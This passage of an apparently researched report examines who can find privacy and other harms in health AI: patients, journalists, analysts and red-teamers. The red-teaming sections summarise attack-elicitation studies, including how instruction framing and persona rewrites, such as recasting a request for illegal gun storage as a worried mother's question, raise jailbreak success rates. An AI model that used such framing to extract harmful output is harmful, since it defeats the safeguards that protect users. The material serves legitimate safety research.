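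Someone who was not a patient could also have discovered the threat. LINDDUN covers what people can learn from the mere existence of data, and an analyst who applied it to a group for BRCA carriers would have had a good chance of listing the threat. Facebook certainly employed people who could have done this analysis, but it is not publicly known whether any of them had objected.

Downing later learned the analyst's side of the work. In 2022 she and Eric Perakslis, a specialist in health data, published a study of how health companies passed information about cancer patients to Facebook for advertising. Part of their evidence came from records patients had downloaded from their own accounts. Downing is a good example of a double specialist, who knows both what the data mean to patients and how to trace them.

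### Reporters who followed the data

Reporters, rather than patients or the companies' own analysts, exposed several of the largest disclosures of health data by recording what websites and apps sent out. In February 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* examined the traffic from popular phone apps and found that Flo, a period-tracking app, sent Facebook data indicating that a user was having her period or wanted to become pregnant. A year later, *Consumer Reports* found that GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, was sending Facebook, Google and other companies information about the drugs people looked up.

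In June 2022 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the websites of 100 leading US hospitals. On 33 of them, clicking the button to book an appointment sent data to Facebook through the Meta Pixel, code that website owners install to measure their advertising. HIPAA applies to hospitals, so this happened even where privacy law was strictest.

The reporters also found the pixel inside the password-protected patient portals of seven health systems. They could not log in themselves, so they relied on patients who had volunteered to let software record their browsing. The recordings showed that Facebook was receiving information such as the names of medicines and descriptions of allergic reactions. The patients did not know what the portals were sending while they used them.

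The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later took action against some of these companies. It announced a settlement with Flo in 2021. In 2023 it alleged that GoodRx had compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them advertisements. The same year it alleged that the online therapy company BetterHelp had given Facebook and others the email addresses of people seeking therapy, after promising to keep their health information private. As with the BRCA group, being on the list was enough to reveal sensitive information about a person's health.

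These cases suggest that companies can overlook such harms even when their staff have the relevant knowledge. If the FTC was right, somebody at GoodRx chose the drugs, built the lists and uploaded them, and so understood the flow of data better than any patient or reporter. But the company seems to have had nobody who both saw the flow as a threat and had the power to stop it. A flow that brings in customers is especially easy to treat as marketing, and hiring a better analyst would not necessarily have changed this.

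Some users had suspected something similar. One person Kwesi and colleagues interviewed thought companies probably sold what she said about her mental health and used it to influence her purchases. Her suspicion was reasonable, but she did not identify a company, recipient or piece of code, so a developer could not have acted on it. The reporters' findings were specific enough that some hospitals removed the pixel after hearing from them.

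### Chats that reached the public and the courts

Journalists were also the first to report the best-known chatbot leaks. In July 2025 *Fast Company* found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health and other intimate subjects. The users had created a link to share the chat and ticked a box that made it discoverable. OpenAI withdrew the option within days, saying it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. In August *Forbes* reported that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok users had pressed a share button without being warned that the page would become public.

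Technical specialists had good reason to expect this, because anyone who builds websites knows that search engines index public pages, and something similar had already happened. Zhang and colleagues took their 200 conversations from a collection of about 50,000 that people had shared through a browser extension between December 2022 and March 2023. The researchers warned that these users may not have expected the public to see their conversations. By then, other developers were already using the collection to train their own models.

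Ordinary users could also have shown how people understand the word "share". Someone who sends a chat to a sister does not usually think of it as publishing. User testing might have revealed the misunderstanding, but only if the testers had asked participants who they thought could read the shared page.

There are other recipients that hardly any user would anticipate. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that people had deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company over copyright. The court later told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Ruth might imagine her own divorce lawyer asking for her chats, but probably not a newspaper's copyright lawyer. An analyst would need some legal training to predict this. As the Reddit study showed, a reader can sometimes still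 work out a lot about the writer after identifying details are removed.

### Knowing that data flow and knowing that a flow is wrong

Discovering a harmful disclosure involves both learning where the data go and recognising that they should not go there. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* helps to distinguish these two tasks. She argues that privacy requires information to flow in ways that fit the norms of the social setting it comes from, and that it does not require secrecy.

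Describing a flow in her terms means identifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared, such as in confidence or by legal order. Changing any of these can break a norm. An oncologist may tell Ruth's mother about the cancer, and her mother may tell Ruth in confidence. If Ruth's son reads the same diagnosis on the tablet, it has reached someone Ruth's mother did not choose.

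Analysts and reporters are good at establishing that a flow exists, because they can use code, contracts and recordings of network traffic. Those sources do not contain the norm by which to judge the flow. Flo's users could not see what the app was sending, but they needed no help to object once the *Journal* published its findings. Hundreds of them complained to the company, according to the FTC. With the BRCA group, Facebook already knew that outsiders could view the member list, and Downing recognised what that would mean for the women on it.

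Analysts who study privacy often have to guess the norm for what may be shared. Huang and colleagues count a violation whenever the recipient can infer the user's secret. This is a sensible rule for a test, but some people with diabetes tell all their colleagues and would be glad if the travel coordinator understood why they needed a fridge. Others have told no one at work. The message and the recipient would be the same in both cases, so only the user could say whether it was a leak.

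Monteiro and colleagues measured some of these norms. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would be with various recipients using the inferences. The average was 3.8 for the AI company, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. They were more protective of inferences about their relationships than of those about their interests.

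The ratings also show why a general sensitivity score is a poor substitute for asking users. The researchers' software selected half of the inferences because it rated them as especially sensitive, yet average comfort across the whole set was 4 out of 5. Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, often for personal reasons. One objected to an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity because of the political climate. An analyst could have listed gender identity as a sensitive subject, but this participant was also considering who might come to power and what they might do with the information.

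Users know a lot about who could hurt them by learning their health information, and it is not always the recipient an analyst would rank first. A man in Kwesi and colleagues' study said that hackers would worry him mainly if they got his credit card or information about his children's school. He thought his weight and self-image were of little interest to anyone, yet he had been discussing them with a chatbot because he did not want to burden his wife. He might be harmed more if his wife saw one of those messages than if a breach exposed his chats along with millions of strangers' chats. Threat models of partner abuse include disclosure to a spouse, but an analyst using them would miss this case because the marriage is not abusive.

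Even false beliefs can contain useful information about norms. Another participant expected chatbots to follow the same privacy laws as counsellors, because health information is sensitive whoever receives it. He was wrong about the law, but his view of what it ought to be is respectable. Henry Bair, a doctor in training, argues for a federal privacy rule for consumer health AI in Wills Eye's *The Most Honest Health Conversations May Be Those the Law Doesn’t Protect*. An analyst who only corrected the participant's mistake would miss the threat that users don't get the privacy they think they were promised.

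Under contextual integrity, however, users' views alone do not determine whether a disclosure is right or wrong. Users differ, as the man who found his feelings uninteresting would with a woman in the same study who felt less safe the more deeply she discussed hers. Norms also change as people get used to new practices. If everyone came to expect health assistants to pass data to advertisers, the practice would be acceptable under a theory that only compared data flows with expectations.

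Nissenbaum argues that people should also judge an information flow by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Medicine depends on patients speaking frankly and seeking care when they need it. Fear of disclosure can discourage both, as when the migrant domestic worker hesitated to take a Covid test because of what the health service might pass on. A lawyer or an analyst can make this argument without having been a patient.

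## Whether it matters more who is asked or how they are asked

Facebook's engineers could probably have worked out why a list of women with BRCA mutations was sensitive if somebody had asked them who might want it. Many of the harms that analysts overlook are similarly easy to understand once someone raises them. Perhaps analysts miss them because their instructions direct their attention elsewhere, and anyone would find them with the right *elicitation*, meaning the questions, examples and materials that an organiser uses to help people identify threats.

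If how people are asked matters more than who is asked, a company could improve its threat models by rewriting a page of instructions, without holding a workshop. The workshops do not rule this out, because the questions differed as well as the people. Organisers asked participants about their lives, while analysts usually start from a product.

### The same attack with different instructions

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming efforts, of which 38 used people and 190 used automated methods. The instructions varied so much that two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm could receive almost entirely different ones. Some organisers told red-teamers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories.

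The researchers then ran a simulation. They took instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The least detailed version might mention only physical harm, and the most detailed might specify instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

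Attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15%) than when they didn't (19%). Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Naming a very specific harm helped only with psychological harm.

Feffer and colleagues also compared the choice of harm with the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. So the subject of the instructions mattered almost as much as the model under test. Part of this effect has little to do with wording, because models refuse some kinds of harmful request more firmly than others. The researchers also deliberately varied only the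 kind of harm and the level of detail, so other features of the original instructions, such as their examples and definitions, could explain the differences.

The simulation provides little direct evidence about affected users. The attackers were AI models, which have no family or employer to worry about. The researchers counted successful attacks rather than different kinds of harm, so an attacker could reach 22% by exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. The researchers say that simulations are no substitute for studies of people. But they also conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody looked for, and this applies to human red teams too. For example, a team told to extract dangerous medical advice from Ruth's assistant would learn nothing about who picks up the tablet.

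Some evidence suggests that wording affects people as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of how harmful a request was could differ by 100 points between two versions with the same dangerous content but different surface wording. However, the wording of the requests changed while the raters' instructions stayed the same.

### Stories and tools that prompt people

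*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation on 45 people. Most had technical backgrounds, and the researchers did not recruit them as patients. All attended a short tutorial, then described good and bad uses of a health product, such as an always-on audio monitor for older people with dementia.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 15. One group started writing straight after the tutorial. Another first read two short AI-generated stories, one in which the product helped someone and one in which it did harm. The third also discussed the stories with AI characters who played experts, such as a nurse or an engineer, while an AI moderator asked questions.

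| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share of harms in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Privacy violations named | 14 | 10 | 8 |

The three most common types of harm were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or its benefits, and privacy violations. These made up 79.1% of the answers in the group without stories. People who read and discussed the stories named hardly any more harms, but their answers covered all 17 types found in the study. They included two cases of violence carried out using technology, which affected users should be better placed to identify.

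Privacy violations, however, fell from 14 to 8, a change in the wrong direction for anyone worried about sensitive inference and disclosure. The stories may explain the drop if they dealt mainly with other harms. In a sample story that the researchers generated for a different product, which these participants did not read, an AI system flags a construction worker as at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps, and his doctor ignores his explanation that the job is strenuous. A story about a leaked diagnosis might well have had the opposite effect, in which case the choice of story would be an important decision for a workshop organiser.

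The gain in variety is also less certain than the table suggests. The two people who sorted the answers into types agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.44). The discussion sessions lasted longer, and the AI characters may have suggested some of the harms. Nobody checked whether the harms were realistic.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested a tool for people who build AI prototypes. When a developer writes instructions for a model, Farsight shows news reports about similar products that went wrong. It also generates a tree of possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms they could suffer. The developer can edit the tree or add to it.

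The 42 participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered a filter for toxic comments, using either Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for developers with a list of 20 types of harm. Last, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. In this last task, people who had used Farsight named an average of 2.4 more harms than in the first, those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.1 fewer.

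The guide covered many topics, so a list of categories was apparently not enough. This is consistent with the simulated attacks, where examples helped but definitions didn't, although the tasks were very different.

Farsight also changed what people considered first. Before using it, most started with faults in the software. Afterwards, more started with who would use the product and who else it could affect. Developers can therefore learn to look for harms to bystanders, though the study did not test whether the habit lasts beyond the next half hour.

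Seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged the added harms to be about as likely and severe as the earlier ones. But they barely agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, and none took part as a member of an affected group. Participants said the hardest part was imagining how different people would use the product. One admitted that they had started from an American point of view and had not considered that a government might use such a feature to monitor phones. The migrant domestic workers in the UK thought of government surveillance without the help of software.

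### When red-teamers belong to the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) did the reverse, comparing different people who had the same kind of instructions. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, recruited 225 red-teamers to attack one of the company's models. Some had to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half.

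Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded, although members should have done better if experience of prejudice helps people find a model's weaknesses. The two groups did differ when judging the conversations. Members said the model had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

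The raters' written reasons suggest that members and outsiders were looking for different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more concerned when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more willing to accept a disclaimer as a defence.

This is limited evidence that instructions determine which harms people find, while identity affects how they judge them. That conclusion would suit Wynne's view that affected people help to define what counts as a harm, but the attackers had little opportunity to use special knowledge. Their instructions already named the rule to break, the group to target and the kind of use to imitate. They chose the topic and the words, whereas participants in a threat modelling workshop choose the threat. Common stereotypes are also familiar to people outside the group, but hardly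 anyone outside Dana's marriage knows that her husband reads her chats.

Weidinger and colleagues also sorted conversations into 20 topics, using their own exercise, two earlier ones, and real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the users' conversations but only about 1% of the red-teamers' in *STAR*, and less than that in the other two exercises. This gap is worrying for a health assistant, whose main job is to give advice. It could exist because users notice different problems than red-teamers do, but the red-teamers also had other targets, and many users may have flagged answers that were merely unhelpful.

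### Writing the knowledge down

Even if affected people know more, analysts might be able to use their knowledge. In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) draw on research into abuse through technology to propose a checklist called HARMS (harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance). Each heading comes with questions for the designer. The right-hand column below applies them to a health assistant like the one Dana's husband set up for her.

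| Heading | Question for the designer | Possible threat to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Which features could cause a disturbance? | Her husband sets repeated alerts about her weight |
| Access and infiltration | Can one user keep more access than the others? | He created the account, so he can always get back in |
| Restrictions | Can one user remove another's access? | He disconnects her records before an appointment |
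| Manipulation and tampering | Can someone edit information to make a user doubt their memory? | He deletes a medication reminder and tells her she never set one |
| Surveillance | Can users see each other's activity? | He reads her questions in the chat history |

An analyst who had never met Dana could have written this table. STRIDE would probably have produced some of it, but it has no harassment category. Turk and colleagues applied both STRIDE and HARMS to a smart speaker. They identified abusive messages read aloud by the speaker and alarms set to go off late at night only when using HARMS. STRIDE was better for physical tampering, such as disconnecting the mute button. The researchers did both analyses themselves and knew the research on abuse well, so they did not test whether an ordinary engineer would find the same threats.

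The best argument for checklists is that a company can use one every time it changes a product, which it could not do with a workshop. Checklists also let people draw on knowledge they do not have themselves, as the pharmacist did with von der Assen and colleagues' catalogue of threats.

The objection to a checklist is that it contains only what somebody has already noticed. All five HARMS headings concern one person misusing a system against another. An analyst using these questions would miss the bank that revealed a trans customer's legal name, because nobody there was misusing anything. The analyst would also not learn that a domestic worker might avoid a Covid test because she feared for her housemates.

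Checklists can improve, as when Wuyts recommended adding inference to LINDDUN, but somebody first had to look for threats without the list. It might be sensible to use checklists for routine changes and hold occasional workshops to find out what the checklists lack.

### Characters in place of people

Designers have long used personas, short descriptions of imagined people, to keep users in mind. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave personas to an AI model that rewrites attacks on other models. For example, the model rewrote a request for help keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions as a question from a worried stay-at-home mother.

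The researchers tested the method on six models. Without personas, 15.3% of attacks succeeded. AI-generated personas of expert red-teamers raised this to 22.3%, but those of ordinary users raised it only to 16.0%. The user personas produced the most varied attacks, with a diversity score of 0.67, compared with 0.59 without personas. But this score measures how few words the attacks have in common, so a yoga instructor and a mother who asked for the same dangerous information in different words would increase it without revealing a new kind of harm.

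Eleven professionals who evaluate AI systems tried writing their own personas. Ten of them described themselves in at least one, and all were surprised by some of the attacks the software produced from their descriptions. So personas can give people ideas they would not have had alone. But one participant said most of the attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Deng and colleagues accept that personas can be stereotypical and do not replace real people's perspectives. Where the stakes are high, they recommend that people with relevant experience review the personas or help write them.

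*PrivacySIM* (2026) points out that simulated users would let developers run quick, cheap privacy checks early in a design. But people's privacy decisions are hard to predict from a description, since somebody who worries about telling a chatbot something may still do so to get a more personal answer. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) also considers privacy a difficult area for synthetic personas, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites research showing that giving a model a persona can amplify stereotypes. These problems also affect tests with simulated patients.

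Zhao and colleagues repeated the storytelling experiment with 150 simulated participants and got broadly the same result, with more types of harm named after stories and discussion. But the 50 simulated people in the discussion group named 193 harms and never mentioned economic loss or violence carried out with technology. The 15 real people in that group had mentioned these seven times, and at the same rate the simulated group would have mentioned them about 20 times. The simulated people also named environmental harms, which no real participant had. The numbers are small and depend on how the researchers sorted the answers, but they suggest that a simulation can reproduce the overall pattern and still miss particular threats.

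### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The storytelling and Farsight studies varied how people were asked but did not compare affected users with analysts. *STAR* varied who was asked and kept the instructions the same. Researchers would have to vary both in one study to separate the two effects, and no known study of a health assistant has done so.

They could recruit users and analysts as in the fair comparison described earlier, then randomly assign half of each group to get the plain instruction to list what could go wrong with the assistant. The others would get richer elicitation, with stories, questions about when they last felt uneasy, and time to imagine other households. Judges would then count the valid, serious harms each person named in the categories of stigma, exposure to a partner or employer, and harm to bystanders. The numbers below are invented averages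 per person.

| What matters | Users, plain | Users, rich | Analysts, plain | Analysts, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how people are asked | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Only who is asked | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Both, independently | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Rich elicitation draws out experience | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

If the first row were right, companies could keep their analysts and change the instructions. The last row would mean that workshops need both affected people and good questions. It would also mean that a quick survey of users, such as the seven-minute one by Li and colleagues, badly underestimates what they know. To tell the last two rows apart, researchers would calculate how much the gap between users and analysts changes:

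change in the gap = (users, rich − analysts, rich) − (users, plain − analysts, plain)

In the third row this is (9 − 6) − (6 − 3) = 0, because better elicitation helps both groups equally. In the last row it is (10 − 5) − (4 − 4) = 5.

The stories must not give away the answers. If one featured a teenager with a shared tablet, participants who listed that threat would only be repeating the story. The Farsight study largely avoided this problem by having people practise on one product and testing them on another. People in the plain groups should also spend as long on the task as those in the other groups. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to be affected users, so differences in education or confidence could still explain part of any gap between users and analysts.

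The experiment would need a fairly large number of people. The change in the gap combines four averages, and the uncertainty in each adds to the total. If the number of harms per person has a standard deviation of s (a measure of how widely people differ) and each of the four groups has n people, then:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × 2s / √n

With a standard deviation of two harms and 15 people per group, as in the storytelling study, the margin of error would be about two harms in either direction, nearly as large as the improvement from Farsight. Halving it would take 60 people per group, or 240 in total.

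## What taking part costs, who is left out and whether products change

There could be good reasons not to ask affected users to look for harms, even if they are very good at finding them. Looking for ways an AI system could hurt you can be distressing, and it achieves little if the company ignores the results. The people at greatest risk may also be the least likely to take part.

### The cost to people who test for harms to themselves

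The best measurements of the burden of taking part come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study in South Korea. Many people there look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which are known by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. The researchers asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to spend 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

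The researchers first used a questionnaire to screen volunteers for signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness. They turned away seven of the 117 people who had expressed interest and told those seven where to find counselling. During the sessions, staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time on full pay. Afterwards, participants had a break with an optional guided meditation, then an interview and a debriefing, and could ask for free counselling for a week.

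Even with these precautions, the session affected them. The table compares their answers before and after the task. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect size of 1.08 would mean that about 17 of the 20 became more distressed.

| What the scale measures | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
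| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Expecting others to judge them by the stereotype | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | |

The fall in regard for the group is the weakest of these results (p = 0.049) and, unlike the three increases, would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing six measures at once. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether reading insults about somebody else's university would have been just as unpleasant. No participant reported lasting distress, but the researchers did not repeat the measurements later.

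Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One participant said of the chatbot's insults that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the training data came from society at large. Some began to wonder whether the insults were true. A man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed because he had to keep presenting himself as inferior.

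Most participants nevertheless valued the experience, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short. Participants based their attacks on humiliations they had experienced. A private tutor, for example, had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks him on the phone to a friend. Participants described feeling skilled, more wary of AI and able to protect others like them. One volunteer, who received $38 for a session of up to two and a half hours, said that wounds like hers had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical.

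The evidence for this sense of agency is weaker than the evidence for distress. It comes from interviews straight after the task, with researchers who had presented the work as a way to make AI safer, and participants' scores for positive feelings did not rise. Participants also believed that outsiders could not have asked such deep questions, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. In *STAR*, the Google DeepMind study, members of a group were no better than outsiders at provoking replies prejudiced against that group, though they judged the results differently. If that holds more widely, it may be kinder to let outsiders do the attacking and ask members of the group to judge a small selection of the replies.

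### What this means for patients

Threat modelling should usually be easier on people than red teaming, because nobody has to provoke harmful responses from the system. Ruth can say that her son might read the oncologist's letter, and she doesn't have to make it happen. But workshop organisers also ask people to remember when they last felt unsafe. Slupska and colleagues prepared for this by adding breaks to their workshops on sensitive subjects and naming an organiser for distressed participants to talk to.

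Having patients red-team a health assistant would be riskier. Someone who has been suicidal might have to get it to encourage suicide, and a woman with cancer might have to make it tell her that her illness was her fault. Kim and colleagues' participants found the chatbot's insults hard to dismiss partly because it seemed so well informed. A frightened patient could find a confident, false prognosis even harder to dismiss. Clinicians could do this testing instead, perhaps using scenarios that patients have helped write.

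People who take part in a health workshop also give up some privacy. A participant may have to tell strangers about an illness in order to explain how other people found out about it, and a recording of the workshop creates another copy of that information. Anonymous typed answers help with this, but they would not protect Dana, who could be in danger if her husband found out where she had been.

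### Who does not come

Screening can protect people but also exclude some of those with the most to report. Disturbed sleep, one of the warning signs in the Korean study, is common among people with cancer, chronic pain or depression. A health study that excluded people for it would turn away many of the patients it needed. The study could instead offer them a less upsetting task.

Workshops that are open to everyone can also leave people out. Slupska and colleagues' open workshops tended to attract well-educated people who were already fairly comfortable with technology. The researchers attribute this to their own social circles, the groups they worked with and the urban venues. Their description of the participants is an impression, because they collected no data on education, class or disability, and asked about race only in the last three workshops. They call this a significant oversight.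 Organisers of a workshop on health assistants who made the same mistake would not know whether any participants had been seriously ill.

Several participants suspected that their privileged backgrounds had made them complacent about security. If they were right, a group of privileged volunteers might identify few threats, and the organisers could easily mistake this for a sign that few exist.

In *Participation is The Medicine For AI Healthcare*, Strange and Davis list other barriers, including lack of time or pay, language, disability, immigration status and fear of retaliation. They chair a working group on participation at HealthAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI in health. Their article is a position statement and does not measure how many people each barrier keeps away. The group has its own difficulty with representation, as its 18 other listed members include employees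 of Merck and Siemens Healthineers but only one person described as a patient partner.

Bystanders are especially hard to reach. A company that recruited through its app would never find Ruth's mother, who doesn't use it. Ruth could speak for her, but Ruth uploaded the letter and may not want to dwell on how her mother would feel about that. An ovarian cancer charity could probably find people in the mother's position who would speak more freely.

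The very ill pose a similar problem. The Massachusetts researchers, for example, could not interview the sickest hospital patients. Nurses, relatives and people who have recovered can describe some of what happens, but a bereaved husband may never have known what his wife asked a chatbot. A workshop should at least record who was missing, so that readers of its threat model do not assume those people had nothing to add.

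### The charge of token participation

Some critics think that much of what is called participation in AI gives people very little influence. Two of the best-known critiques, both from 2022, are *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* by Sloane and colleagues and *Power to the People?* by Birhane and colleagues. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) summarises both.

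Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, consultation and justice. People who label data or simply use a chatbot already participate as workers, since companies need what they produce, but the work is often hidden and badly paid. Consultation is typically a short workshop about one part of a system. Participation as justice means a long partnership that tries to correct unequal power. "Participation washing" is the charge that a company takes credit for listening while keeping the important decisions to itself. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can use participation to increase their profits. They also point out that it is "never everyone" who is invited to take part.

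Ruth's provider could be guilty of this if it asked her to choose between two consent screens and then advertised that patients helped design the assistant. After a threat modelling workshop, the company would still choose what to do about each threat, and could choose to do nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, ranks participation in five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. A single evening's workshop would usually be no more than consultation.

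Lupetti and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on participatory AI and social justice published between 2019 and mid-2025. Only four described partnerships so equal that the roles of researchers and participants were hard to tell apart. Eighteen papers focused on the early stage of defining the problem, four on systems already in use, and four on a system's whole life. Many proposed theories or frameworks and reported no practical work.

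The review did not examine whether any product changed, so it is not evidence that participation is ineffective. It probably also overstates how much power is shared, because its search selected papers with the word "justice" in the abstract, and a company that holds a focus group before a launch is unlikely to use that word to describe it.

### What companies do with bad news

Even trained staff can struggle to get a finding accepted. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 testers, engineers, managers and researchers in China whose work involved red teaming. Red teaming often began only after the software was finished, sometimes just before release, when a serious finding could mean an expensive delay.

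One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team broke into an AI weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop the attacks. An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second least compliant with safety rules in its industry, which was enough to avoid attention from regulators.

If employees meet this much resistance, a workshop of outsiders will presumably find it even harder to delay a product. The red-teamers often had little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Few red-teamers had drawn on research with users, and they answered vaguely when the interviewers asked whom they were protecting. One company did recruit users, but to carry out disruptive attacks, which would make no use of what Ruth knows about her family.

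These accounts show how companies can bury findings, but not how often they do. The interviewees were mostly young, more than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. In a more encouraging account, a company arranged for a counsellor to help users who showed signs of psychological distress while testing its AI therapist, because it felt it owed them this for their help.

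Reports from outsiders have sometimes led to product changes. Facebook closed its member lists after Andrea Downing reported the leak from the BRCA group, some hospitals removed the Meta Pixel, and OpenAI withdrew the option that put shared chats into search results. All three findings were specific enough to act on, and those about the hospitals and OpenAI came from journalists, who could publish them whatever the organisation decided. A workshop that reports only to the company can't apply the same pressure, so its organisers should probably insist on the right to publish.

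### Reports that developers can use

Developers sometimes ignore a user's complaint because they cannot tell what it means or how to fix the fault. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Over three weeks, 45 university students looked for harmful images and filed 164 reports. A form asked what they had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. The last question helps even if nobody adopts the suggestion, because the answer often clarifies what the person objected to.

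Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry then reviewed the reports. All ten said the reports helped them understand the harms better and could help them act. This is good evidence that users can write reports developers understand. But the reviewers were looking at somebody else's product and imagining how they would use such reports in their own jobs. None had to delay a launch, as the managers Ren and colleagues interviewed would have had to.

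Several reviewers said they would prioritise reports that surprised other users. One explained that surprise showed how people might react if somebody posted the image on Twitter. This is a sensible way to protect a company's reputation, but it would do little for Dana. A husband reading his wife's messages would surprise few people who work with abused women, and the story is unlikely to spread online.

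The researchers also paid 84 people to check whether they could understand why each report described a harm. On average, 80% could. But in a few cases, every member of the research team understood a report while most of the checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. A majority vote could therefore reject reports from the people a workshop had worked hardest to recruit.

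In a follow-up study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested a shopping chatbot both with and without AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports. Attacks succeeded 14.2% of the time with the agents' help and 4.0% without it. But the testers often accepted the agents' judgments and drafts with little change, which could leave a developer with a fluent report that contains little of what the tester thought.

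Four people who work on responsible AI told Park and colleagues that, before acting on the results, they would need to know which risks the testers had and had not covered, and to be able to repeat an attack after a fix. A developer could easily repeat the dinner request on Ruth's tablet and check whether meals for pregnant women still appeared. A developer could also test whether the assistant asks before it remembers another person's diagnosis, though not whether Ruth's mother feels betrayed. Organisers could help by turning each threat into something a developer can check, while keeping the participant's own words beside it.

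### Panels, repeat workshops and joint teams

Supporters of participation have partial answers to these objections. The simplest is to pay participants, but paying per report would leave much of the work unpaid, because the students in the *WeAudit* study tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed. Paying a standing panel of patients by the hour would be fairer, but its members might become reluctant to criticise the company or start to think like its staff. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model became less creative in attacking it. Replacing some of the panel each year would help.

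Slupska and colleagues recommend a series of workshops because many of their participants ran out of time. Repeating workshops also makes sense because products change, as Health in ChatGPT did between July and November. Strange and Davis also want participation to be routine, and they want documented harms to lead to redesign. They suggest that governments and insurers use their purchasing power to demand this. That could work for hospital software, but no government or insurer buys Ruth's assistant for her.

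Joint teams can combine the knowledge of users and analysts, as Downing and Fred Trotter did. Lupetti and colleagues recommend lasting alliances between researchers and community organisations, because a project otherwise tends to end when its funding ends. These alliances take a lot of time to build. The Norwegian metalworkers had a union that could bargain with employers and win a national agreement, an advantage that most patients lack.

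Members of such a team can do different work. Of the nine students who commented most often on other people's *WeAudit* reports, seven had filed only one or two of their own. Similarly, somebody too ill for a two-hour workshop might be able to read a list of threats at home and say which matter.

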